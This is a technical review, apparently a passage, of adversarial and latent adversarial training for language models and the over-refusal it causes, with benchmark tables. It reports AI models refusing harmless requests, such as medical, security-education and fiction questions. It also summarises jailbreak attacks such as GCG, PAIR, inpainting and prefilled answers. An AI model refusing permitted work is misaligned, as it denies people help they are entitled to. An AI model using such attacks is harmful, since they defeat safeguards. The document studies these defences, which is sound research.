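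Refusal training alone made all four models refuse more harmless requests, and it more than doubled refusals in Mistral. Compared with refusal training alone, ReFAT barely raised refusals in Gemma and Qwen and slightly lowered them in Mistral, so the adversary doesn't always cause over-refusal. In Llama, however, refusals rose from 18.6% with refusal training to 44.6% with targeted LAT, a difference too large to dismiss as noise even with only 130 prompts.

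The correction might not work as well elsewhere. Yi and colleagues trained the classifiers on 13 OR-Bench prompts from each of ten categories, or 130 in total, and the test also has 130 prompts. They kept the classifiers' prompts separate from the ones used in adversarial training, but their description of the data doesn't rule out overlap with the test. If the two sets are the same, the correction's effect is overstated.

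The classifier also never learns to recognize truly harmful requests. Nothing in the formula prevents the correction from affecting these requests, though Yi and colleagues expect it not to, and a harmful request may well resemble the alarming prompts more than the ordinary ones. On Mistral, the correction raised the success rate of their strongest attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama, it lowered the rate from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is hard to explain, since making a request look innocent shouldn't make the model more likely to refuse it. The same attack succeeded 63% of the time against the corrected Llama model on requests from AdvBench.

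### Who gets refused

OR-Bench's ten categories are deception, harassment, harmful content, hate, illegal activity, privacy, self-harm, sexual content, unethical behaviour and violence. Many people have good reasons to ask about these subjects. A nurse may need to know what dose of a painkiller damages the liver, and a parent may want to recognise the signs of self-harm. An office trainer may need to explain why people click on links in phishing emails, and a crime novelist may need to describe a plausible poisoning. Merzouk and colleagues name medical and chemical questions, security education and fiction as the areas where defences based on refusal tend to fail.

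Models trained against an adversary that writes real prompts may over-refuse fiction the most. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against jailbreaks that another model discovered through reinforcement learning, then broke down its refusals on XSTest by prompt type. The model answered more than 60% of harmless prompts in the factual categories, but refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or described a game or story. Jailbreaks often use role play and invented scenarios, so the model had apparently learned to refuse based on the framing itself. A latent adversary instead shifts the activations of plainly worded requests, so LAT models may refuse a different mix of harmless prompts.

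Ordinary safety-trained models make related mistakes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found many wrongful refusals of harmless prompts about persuasion, political disagreement and socially sensitive topics. Llama-3-8B, for instance, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Across the models, the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. A weak correlation between different companies' models also doesn't mean that one developer can train a given model harder to refuse harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones. It does suggest that differences in training data and method matter a good deal.

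How much a developer notices the extra refusals will depend on who uses the model. Suppose 1% of the requests to a general assistant resemble the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. If the refusal rate on those requests rises from 53% to 99%, the assistant will refuse an additional 0.46% of all requests, which could easily go unnoticed in overall satisfaction scores. If half of a security instructor's requests resemble these prompts, the same change will make the model refuse an additional 23% of the instructor's requests.

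## Why would robustness to shifted representations cost anything?

The toy refusal score shows how a model can start refusing harmless questions while keeping its accuracy on ordinary ones. The model refuses when w·h + b is above zero, and the worst shift of length 3 lowers the harmful request's score from 2 to −1. Training can fix this by moving that request's representation until it scores 3.5 before the shift. It can also leave every representation unchanged and raise b by 1.5, but this raises every request's score, so the model may refuse some harmless requests too.

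| Request | Original score | After raising b by 1.5 | After moving only the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 (refuses) | 3.5 (refuses) | 3.5 (refuses) |
| Harmful, under the worst shift | −1 (complies) | 0.5 (refuses) | 0.5 (refuses) |
| Borderline but harmless | −0.5 (answers) | 1.0 (refuses) | −0.5 (answers) |
| Ordinary question | −4 (answers) | −2.5 (answers) | −4 (answers) |

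Both changes give the same protection, but raising b makes the model refuse the borderline request. Its MMLU score would not drop, because almost all MMLU questions are like the one at −4. But it would refuse many more of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, which are like the one at −0.5.

The budget determines whether raising b enough to protect the harmful request also makes the model refuse the borderline one. With a budget of 3, b must be above 1 to protect the harmful request and below 0.5 to keep the borderline one answered, so no value works. With a budget of 2, any b between 0 and 0.5 does both. Such a value exists only when the gap between the two requests' scores, 2.5 here, is larger than the budget. Real models don't decide with one score, so the numbers only illustrate how accuracy tests and over-refusal tests can give conflicting results.

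### An update for one request changes others

A real model has no single constant b, but every request passes through the same weights, so training on harmful requests also changes the answers to harmless ones. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured this effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat during safety fine-tuning without an adversary. They found that the gradients from different harmful requests pointed in similar directions, so their effects add up over training, while those from harmless requests were scattered.

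For each borderline prompt they computed two gradients, g_help from training on the correct, helpful answer and g_refuse from training on a refusal. Let m be the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the helpful answer. A training step of size η on harmful requests, whose average gradient is ḡ, changes m by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot \bar g$$

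The harmful gradients were more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so Δm was typically positive. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests therefore also pushed it towards refusing borderline ones, even though the training data paired borderline requests with helpful answers. This effect is the closest counterpart in a real model to raising b.

Chen, Hao and colleagues also plotted the model's activations in two dimensions. Harmful and borderline requests were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. Their method, GOAL, adds a loss that pushes the two groups apart at the final layer. It also removes the directions that dominate the harmful prompts' gradients from the borderline prompts' gradients. Compared with the next-best method, GOAL improved over-refusal by up to 14% and safety by up to 1.2%, in relative terms. This fits the toy example, in which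 moving the harmful request away has no downside. But GOAL makes both changes at once, and the experiments don't show whether it would work as well with latent attacks.

No training can teach a model to tell some harmful requests from harmless ones, because a locksmith and a burglar may ask how to open a lock in exactly the same words. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats the trade-off partly as a problem of resolving such ambiguity. It trains a reasoning model to examine unsafe interpretations of a request without letting them dictate the final response. The model refused fewer harmless requests than an earlier method did and was more robust to attacks on its reasoning, such as prefilled text. Since both measures improved, at least some of the over-refusal that usually accompanies robustness must come from the training method.

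### Arguments from image classifiers

The best-known theoretical argument for a trade-off predates chat models. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus noise with standard deviation 1.

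A weak feature is almost useless alone, but averaging all d of them reduces the noise to 1/√d. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which gives the average the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The strong feature has size 1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

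More generally, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier's robust accuracy on this problem is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right under attack at most 19% of the time. The limit comes from the problem itself, so more training data doesn't raise it. In their experiments on real images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many.

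A chat model might similarly use many weak cues in the wording to tell a toxicology student's question from a poisoner's. If a shift within the budget can erase all those cues, the trained model would have to rely on the subject matter and refuse both. This would also explain why scores on knowledge tests drop less, since latent adversarial training usually attacks only the representations of harmful requests and leaves the cues for answering algebra questions intact. But this is reasoning by analogy, because Tsipras and colleagues experimented only on image classifiers.

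Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the trade-off an explicit part of training. They split a classifier's error under attack into natural error, on unaltered inputs, and boundary error, on inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of inputs it classifies differently. In one example, the correct label alternates between narrow stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error but always fails under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. A chat model that refuses every request is robust in much the same way, because an attack can't change its answer.

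Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X),Y\bigr) + \beta \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X),f(X')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered examples, and the second, weighted by β, penalises predictions that change under the worst shift. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 added only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by another 5.3 points. On handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy fell by just 0.25 points across the whole range of β, probably because the task is easier.

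Later work disputed that the trade-off is inevitable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual attack budget. They proved that if classes are more than twice the budget apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They therefore blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, and found that dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the gap between training and test performance.

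Even when such a classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always learns a perfectly accurate one. It argues that this doesn't guarantee that a classifier with both properties can be learned from data. Extra data can still help in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with unlabelled examples, using an ordinarily trained classifier's predictions on them as targets. Retain losses that train a model to match the original model's predictions use the same idea.

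Yang and colleagues' result applies only partly to refusal. The toy model needs a gap of one budget instead of two, because the adversary attacks only harmful requests. Distances between images are also fixed, while training can move a language model's representations closer together or further apart. Finally, Yang and colleagues note that standard image datasets rarely contain a dog that looks like a cat. Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless requests that look harmful, so the gap is likely to be much smaller on them.

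### A theory of shifted embeddings

Mathematical work on language models has mostly tried to explain why training on shifted vectors should protect against attacks made of words, which is a different question. Fu and Wang (2026) studied it in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, using a simplified transformer with one attention layer and no nonlinear steps. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a linear rule, y = w·x, followed by a new x, and the model must predict its y. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work it out from the examples.

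During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead alters the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ, before the model embeds them. These altered examples stand in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang proved that the trained model's error under this attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

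where the σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. In this model, then, training against shifted embeddings does limit the damage from attacks on the input.

The proof replaces the training loss with an upper bound, assumes particular starting weights, and requires embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. The σ_i belong to the trained model, so they may also change with ε. Because of the constant term at the end, the bound never falls to zero. The task is to predict a number and does not involve refusing requests.

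Although Fu and Wang concentrate on robustness, their formula for the trained model also implies a cost. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and a very long prompt, it reduces to

$$\hat y = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}\; w\,x$$

The correct answer is wx. If σ is 1, the model predicts half the correct value when ε is 1 and a tenth of it when ε is 3, even with no attack. It becomes robust by relying less on the examples, since an adversary might have altered them. A larger σ would reduce the loss, because the shift would then be small compared with the embeddings.

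The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore proposed ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on their spread to CAT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested it on six chat models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The table shows the average success rate across the attacks. The win rate is from AlpacaEval, measured against an older OpenAI model and corrected for length.

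| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

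The results for ER-CAT are mixed, although Fu and Wang conclude that it gives a better trade-off than CAT. It made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but slightly more vulnerable to attacks, and it made Llama 2 and Qwen safer but slightly less useful. On Llama 3.1 and Gemma it did worse than CAT on both measures, and Llama 3.1's win rate fell by 16 points.

The penalty may not be responsible for the gains. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A weaker adversarial loss should by itself produce a more useful and slightly less robust model, which is what happened with Vicuna and Mistral. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which they attribute to their optimiser's rescaling of gradients. Separating the two explanations would require running CAT with the lower weight and no penalty. Until then, the experiments give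 little support to the claim that the spread of singular values matters in real language models.

### Giving the hardest requests more weight

Adversarial training normally averages the loss over all the harmful requests in a batch, so a few that remain easy to attack may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give those requests more weight. Their method, WARDEN, finds the least favourable way to weight the examples, within a limit r on the KL divergence from equal weights, and trains the model on that. If L_i is the loss on example i under attack, the objective works out as

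$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\tau\ge\kappa}\;\Bigl\{(\tau-\kappa)\,r+\tau\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i(\theta)/\tau}\Bigr)\Bigr\}$$

where κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example then influences the update in proportion to e^(L_i/τ). Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. An ordinary average gives the hardest example 25% of the weight. WARDEN gives it about 29% if τ is 10 and 71% if τ is 1. One version of the method learns τ along with the model's weights, and another recomputes the best τ at every step.

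In the toy model, the hardest harmful requests have the lowest scores, which also puts them closest to the harmless requests. If training makes refusal of these harmful requests robust by raising b, over-refusal should increase. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested for over-refusal with the 40 plainly harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote. The table gives some of their results, in percent, before and after adding WARDEN to an existing method. The attack figures are averages over four attacks on 40 harmful requests.

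| Model and existing method | Version of WARDEN | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned τ | 6.3 → 0 | 100 → 65 | 64.2 → 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Recomputed τ | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 | 64.2 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | Learned τ | 3.1 → 1.3 | 90 → 100 | 63.5 → 63.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Learned τ | 22.6 → 19.8 | 97.5 → 55 | 58.2 → 56.4 |
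| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recomputed τ | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 | 58.2 → 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recomputed τ | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 | 51.5 → 52.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | Recomputed τ | 0 → 0.1 | 85 → 97.5 | 45.8 → 45.2 |

Attack success fell in 14 of the 16 comparisons in the full results. The share of harmless requests answered fell in seven, rose in six and stayed the same in three. The rises were of one to five requests out of 40, and four of the falls were of only one or two. The other three models answered 35 to 50 percentage points fewer harmless requests but lost less than two points on MMLU, as we would expect from the toy example. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues single out the Llama 3 model as the main exception to their good results, although both Zephyr models trained with CAPO and WARDEN answered even fewer harmless requests.

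Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this. The publicly released CAT version of Llama 3 answered 85% of the harmless requests, while the version that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained with the same method answered all of them. The Mistral result shows that attack success can fall by half with hardly any increase in refusals, so concentrating on hard examples doesn't always change the threshold for refusing other requests.

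On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest when the reweighting limit r was about 0.1. Larger limits raised it, perhaps because a few extreme examples then dominated the training. In one test with τ held fixed, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than with no reweighting.

### How far the adversary can push

In the toy model, a larger budget forces a larger change in either the representations or the threshold. The budget also matters in experiments on language models, but these don't show how over-refusal changes with it. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, report results only for the budgets they settled on.

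The loss in general performance seems to depend on how effectively the adversary uses its budget as well as on the budget's size, though the evidence is indirect. In their comparison of adversaries, training Llama 3 against untargeted shifts harmed its general performance less than training against targeted ones, but still more than refusal training with no shifts. Training against untargeted shifts also gave much weaker protection against GCG and prefilled answers than training against targeted ones.

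The shape of the permitted region may matter too. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so an ordinary ball allows shifts that are extreme in one direction and trivial in another. In an unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the space so that the limit followed the natural variation of the activations. They also trained small adapters instead of all the weights. With the ordinary ball and full training, adding the adversary lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. With both changes, adding the adversary raised MMLU by 0.8 points, from 43.2 to 44.0, but the model forgot less of what it was meant to forget. Because they made the changes together, the result doesn't show which one helped.

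Using Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues varied the number of steps in each attack and the weight on the retain loss, then plotted robustness against the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered. Their method, DAT, trains on more varied harmful prompts than CAT or MixAT, and it gave a better tradeoff than either at every setting. Even when DAT answered nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was as robust as the earlier methods. The comparison favours DAT because a diffusion language model wrote both the test attack's prompts and DAT's training data. The result still suggests that some of the refusals of harmless prompts in earlier work came from training on too narrow a set of requests.

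### What the retain loss protects

For a harmless prompt x with a sample reply y, and with θ₀ for the original model's weights, the two common retain losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{KL}\bigl[P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr]$$

Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the replies in the dataset, while the KL penalty discourages it from departing from its own earlier predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the penalty works better when the dataset's replies are worse than the model's own, since fine-tuning then teaches the model to write worse answers. They found that more capable models kept their abilities better with the KL penalty, but in their main results they don't compare the two losses on the same model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses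 both, with a weight of 1 on fine-tuning and 0.5 on the KL penalty.

Neither form of the retain loss protects requests unlike those in the harmless dataset. Suppose the dataset contains only ordinary chat, like the question at −4 in the toy example. Raising b moves that question to −2.5, where the model still answers it, so the retain loss hardly increases. Nothing in the training prevents the model from refusing the borderline request. This would explain how a model can keep its MMLU score with either retain loss and still refuse sensitive requests far more often than before.

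Adding borderline prompts to the dataset should help. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for Llama, where half of the 1,000 prompts in the retain set are safe but resemble harmful ones. In the toy example, a penalty on changes to the borderline request would hold it near −0.5, and training would have to move the harmful request instead.

With such prompts, the choice between the two losses also matters because a KL penalty preserves the original model's mistakes. In tests by Merzouk and colleagues, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K. A KL penalty on similar prompts would train the model to keep refusing about that many, whereas fine-tuning on helpful answers could lower the rate.

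## Which attacks still get through, and does broader training stop them?

The harmful prompts used in training largely determine which harmful requests a model learns to refuse, much as the harmless prompts in the retain set determine which harmless requests it keeps answering. A latent adversary shifts the activations of each training request, which prepares the model for requests with similar activations. It may do little for requests whose activations are very different, such as the same question in another language. When Hu and colleagues tried five attacks on the LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least one worked on 94% of harmful requests. Nearly all of that 94% came from one attack, which uses fluent prompts written by another kind of language model. The other four each succeeded at most 15% of the time.

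### Search error and coverage error

Hu and colleagues explain such failures by comparing the loss that training reduces with the loss that matters in use. Let q be the distribution of prompts x and harmful answers r in real language. Training sees only N of these pairs:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim q}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,r)\Bigr],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x_i+\delta,r_i)$$

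Search error arises when the program fails to find the worst δ for a request, and more gradient steps can reduce it. Coverage error arises when the N training requests are a poor sample of q. If they are all direct commands in English, even a perfect search around each one does not prepare the model for a polite question in the past tense. Only more varied requests can reduce coverage error.

The two errors leave a model open to different attacks. A string that GCG finds depends on one model's weights and often fails on others. A prompt that would naturally come before a harmful answer should work on many models, because they all learned from similar text. Hu and colleagues took prompts that targeted Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, including ones trained with LAT and circuit breakers. The prompts generated by a separate language model transferred much better than those from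 GCG or best-of-N.

### Writing requests backwards from the answer

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) is designed to reduce both errors. It requires prompts that fit a given answer, whereas an ordinary language model writes an answer to a given prompt. DAT gets these prompts from LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text and so can write a prompt in front of a fixed answer. The attack that uses such prompts is called inpainting.

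1. For each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, the program fixes a compliant answer and has LLaDA write 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
2. It tries each prompt on the model that it is going to train, scores the replies with StrongREJECT, and keeps the 16 most effective prompts per request, or 1,600 in all.
3. It runs CAT on these prompts, with 20 gradient steps per attack on the token embeddings for Llama and 40 for Qwen.
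4. It adds a KL retain loss on ordinary conversations.

A short theorem supports the idea. Suppose the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M. Let d be the average total variation distance between LLaDA's prompts and real ones, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2Md$$

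where R_diff is the loss averaged over LLaDA's prompts. The bound is useful only if d is small, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate d. Keeping only the most effective prompts also changes their distribution, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

The next table gives their results as percentages, with 100 JailbreakBench requests per attack. Direct sampling draws 1,000 replies to the unaltered request.

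| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct sampling | Inpainting | Any of the five | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
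| DAT without shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

On Llama, CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT all scored between 61.2 and 63.9 on MMLU, close to the original model's 63.8. But they answered only 44.4% to 46.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 66.0% for the original. The circuit-breaker model kept answering harmless prompts, but XSTest was part of its training data.

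DAT's lead in the "any of the five" column comes entirely from inpainting. Only DAT was trained on LLaDA-style prompts. The rate at which at least one of the other four attacks succeeds must lie between the highest of their individual rates and the sum of those rates. That range is 8% to 18% for DAT, 4% to 10% for MixAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 15% to 25% for LAT, so DAT may be no safer than MixAT against those four.

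### Which parts of DAT matter

DAT's two parts, LLaDA's prompts and the shifts, protect against different attacks. Training on the prompts without the shifts cut the success rate of inpainting to 23%, but best-of-N still worked on 88% of requests. Best-of-N never worked on CAT, which uses the shifts without LLaDA's prompts, but inpainting succeeded 88% of the time.

Using more prompts per request also helped. As Hu and colleagues went from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest prompts answered stayed near 40%. But when they trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. They conclude that the prompts must resemble natural ones that lead to harm. However, they ranked the prompts by their effect on the target model, so the benefit might come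 from using harder prompts, whether or not those are more natural.

On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT was again the most robust method, but it lost more accuracy than CAT. DAT's accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MMLU, 4.6 on the easy ARC questions and 3.5 on the harder ones, while CAT's fell by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. DAT used twice as many attack steps as CAT on this model, which may explain part of the difference. The number of steps is also an exception to the paper's statement that it tuned everything on CAT and reused it for DAT. Another exception is the weight on the retain loss on Llama, which was 0.45 for DAT and 0.25 for CAT. The rule of equal training covers only CAT and DAT, because other groups had released the LAT, MixAT and circuit-breaker models.

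The earlier Pareto frontier, on which DAT did best, also measures safety only against inpainting attacks. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* reports that DAT makes its own refusal template more likely and other ways of refusing less likely, and that models trained with it refuse far less often when an attacker supplies a short compliant opening. The paper's alternative trains on prompts from five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and inpainting, and evaluates about 228,000 attempts per training round on Llama.

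### Shifting a rewritten request

MixAT, from 2025, broadens the training requests more cheaply. A language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the adversary then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten version. With R(x) for the possible rewrites of x, the set of permitted attacks is

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

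Each batch uses rewritten requests with probability 0.5 and plain ones otherwise. The ball of shifts is therefore centered on many wordings of a request instead of only the original. The DualAT variant trains on rewrites and shifts in separate batches. MixAT with GCG adds some suffixes found by search.

The next table gives results from *MixAT* for seven attacks on 40 HarmBench requests. All figures are percentages except MT-Bench, which is scored from 0 to 100.

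| Model and training | Any of the seven | XSTest answered | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 90.0 | 98.0 | 73.3 | 60.8 |
| CAT | 82.5 | 48.4 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| LAT, released model | 40.0 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
| LAT, retrained | 67.5 | 84.4 | 72.2 | 55.9 |
| Rewrites only | 70.0 | 84.4 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| DualAT | 37.5 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| MixAT | 25.0 | 40.0 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
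| MixAT with GCG | 15.0 | 47.6 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 100.0 | 99.2 | 85.3 | 77.7 |
| LAT, retrained | 75.0 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 72.7 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 100.0 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 81.1 |
| CAT | 82.5 | 42.0 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| MixAT | 7.5 | 47.2 | 70.3 | 80.7 |

Combining rewrites with shifts gave much more protection than either did alone. After MixAT training, the largest model scored 0.4 points lower on MMLU and answered fewer than half of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from nearly all before training. That model is more than three times the size of any in the accuracy studies described earlier, so greater size doesn't prevent this problem, at least with this recipe. MT-Bench scores also fell far more than MMLU scores on all three models.

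The attacks used in training must keep adapting to the model as it changes. When they were all prepared in advance on the original Llama model, the share of requests on which at least one test attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Computation is less of an obstacle, since by the paper's estimate, training Llama on one H200 graphics processor cost $8.30 with MixAT and $7.10 with LAT, though adding searched suffixes raised the cost of MixAT to $64.20.

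A developer can also adjust the trade-off after training. MixAT stores its changes in a low-rank adapter with matrices A and B, and scaling it by a constant λ gives

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

For Zephyr-7B, values of λ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, and values above 1 led to many more refusals.

Over-refusal can vary widely by chance between training runs. In three runs of MixAT on Zephyr that differed only in random seed, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of the harmful requests each time, and average scores on three multiple-choice tests were within 0.6 points of one another. But the models answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. If two methods are compared using one run of each, a difference of ten or twenty points on XSTest could therefore be due to chance.

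### Broader training can teach a model to refuse the format

Training on varied attack prompts can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look like them. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models of three and eight billion parameters on jailbreak prompts, without a latent adversary. The larger model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%. However, its refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%. The smaller model's refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts reached 90–94%. A control run on the larger model raised refusals of those prompts by only 8–10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the adversarial data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

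The more varied the harmful half of the training data becomes, the more the model needs harmless requests in the same formats.

### Many shifts that do different things

Chen and colleagues broaden the shifts used in training instead of the prompts. Target-free LAT searches for a set of directions at an early layer that have large effects at a deeper layer, each different from the others. In the main experiments, the program adds one of 64 directions to every token at layer 10 and measures the change at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful requests. After ten search steps, it updates the weights 20 times.

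The search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix C that holds the changes. A step that increases this norm as fast as possible adds the same amount to every positive singular value, which helps the small ones proportionally more. Chen and colleagues measure the effect with an effective rank:

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\sigma_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

For singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 16/10, or 1.6. Adding 1 to each gives 4 and 2, which raises the effective rank to 36/20, or 1.8, so the directions spread out instead of all aligning with the strongest one.

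This reasoning applies to changing C directly, but the program can only change the shifts that produce it. In one run the effective rank began at 55, because random directions hardly overlap, but only 17% of the model's replies were harmful. The rank fell to 22 after one step, then recovered to between 39 and 46, by which time 62% to 72% of replies were harmful. Different directions led to role play, code, other languages or plain compliance.

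Chen and colleagues got the same protection for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the 64 most dissimilar directions as from all 512, so most of the 512 were redundant. They didn't compare these with 64 random or similar directions, so the result doesn't show that choosing dissimilar ones was important. In separate tests of the number of directions, 64 also gave most of the benefit. A single targeted shift gave less protection than the 64 dissimilar directions, but more than no shift.

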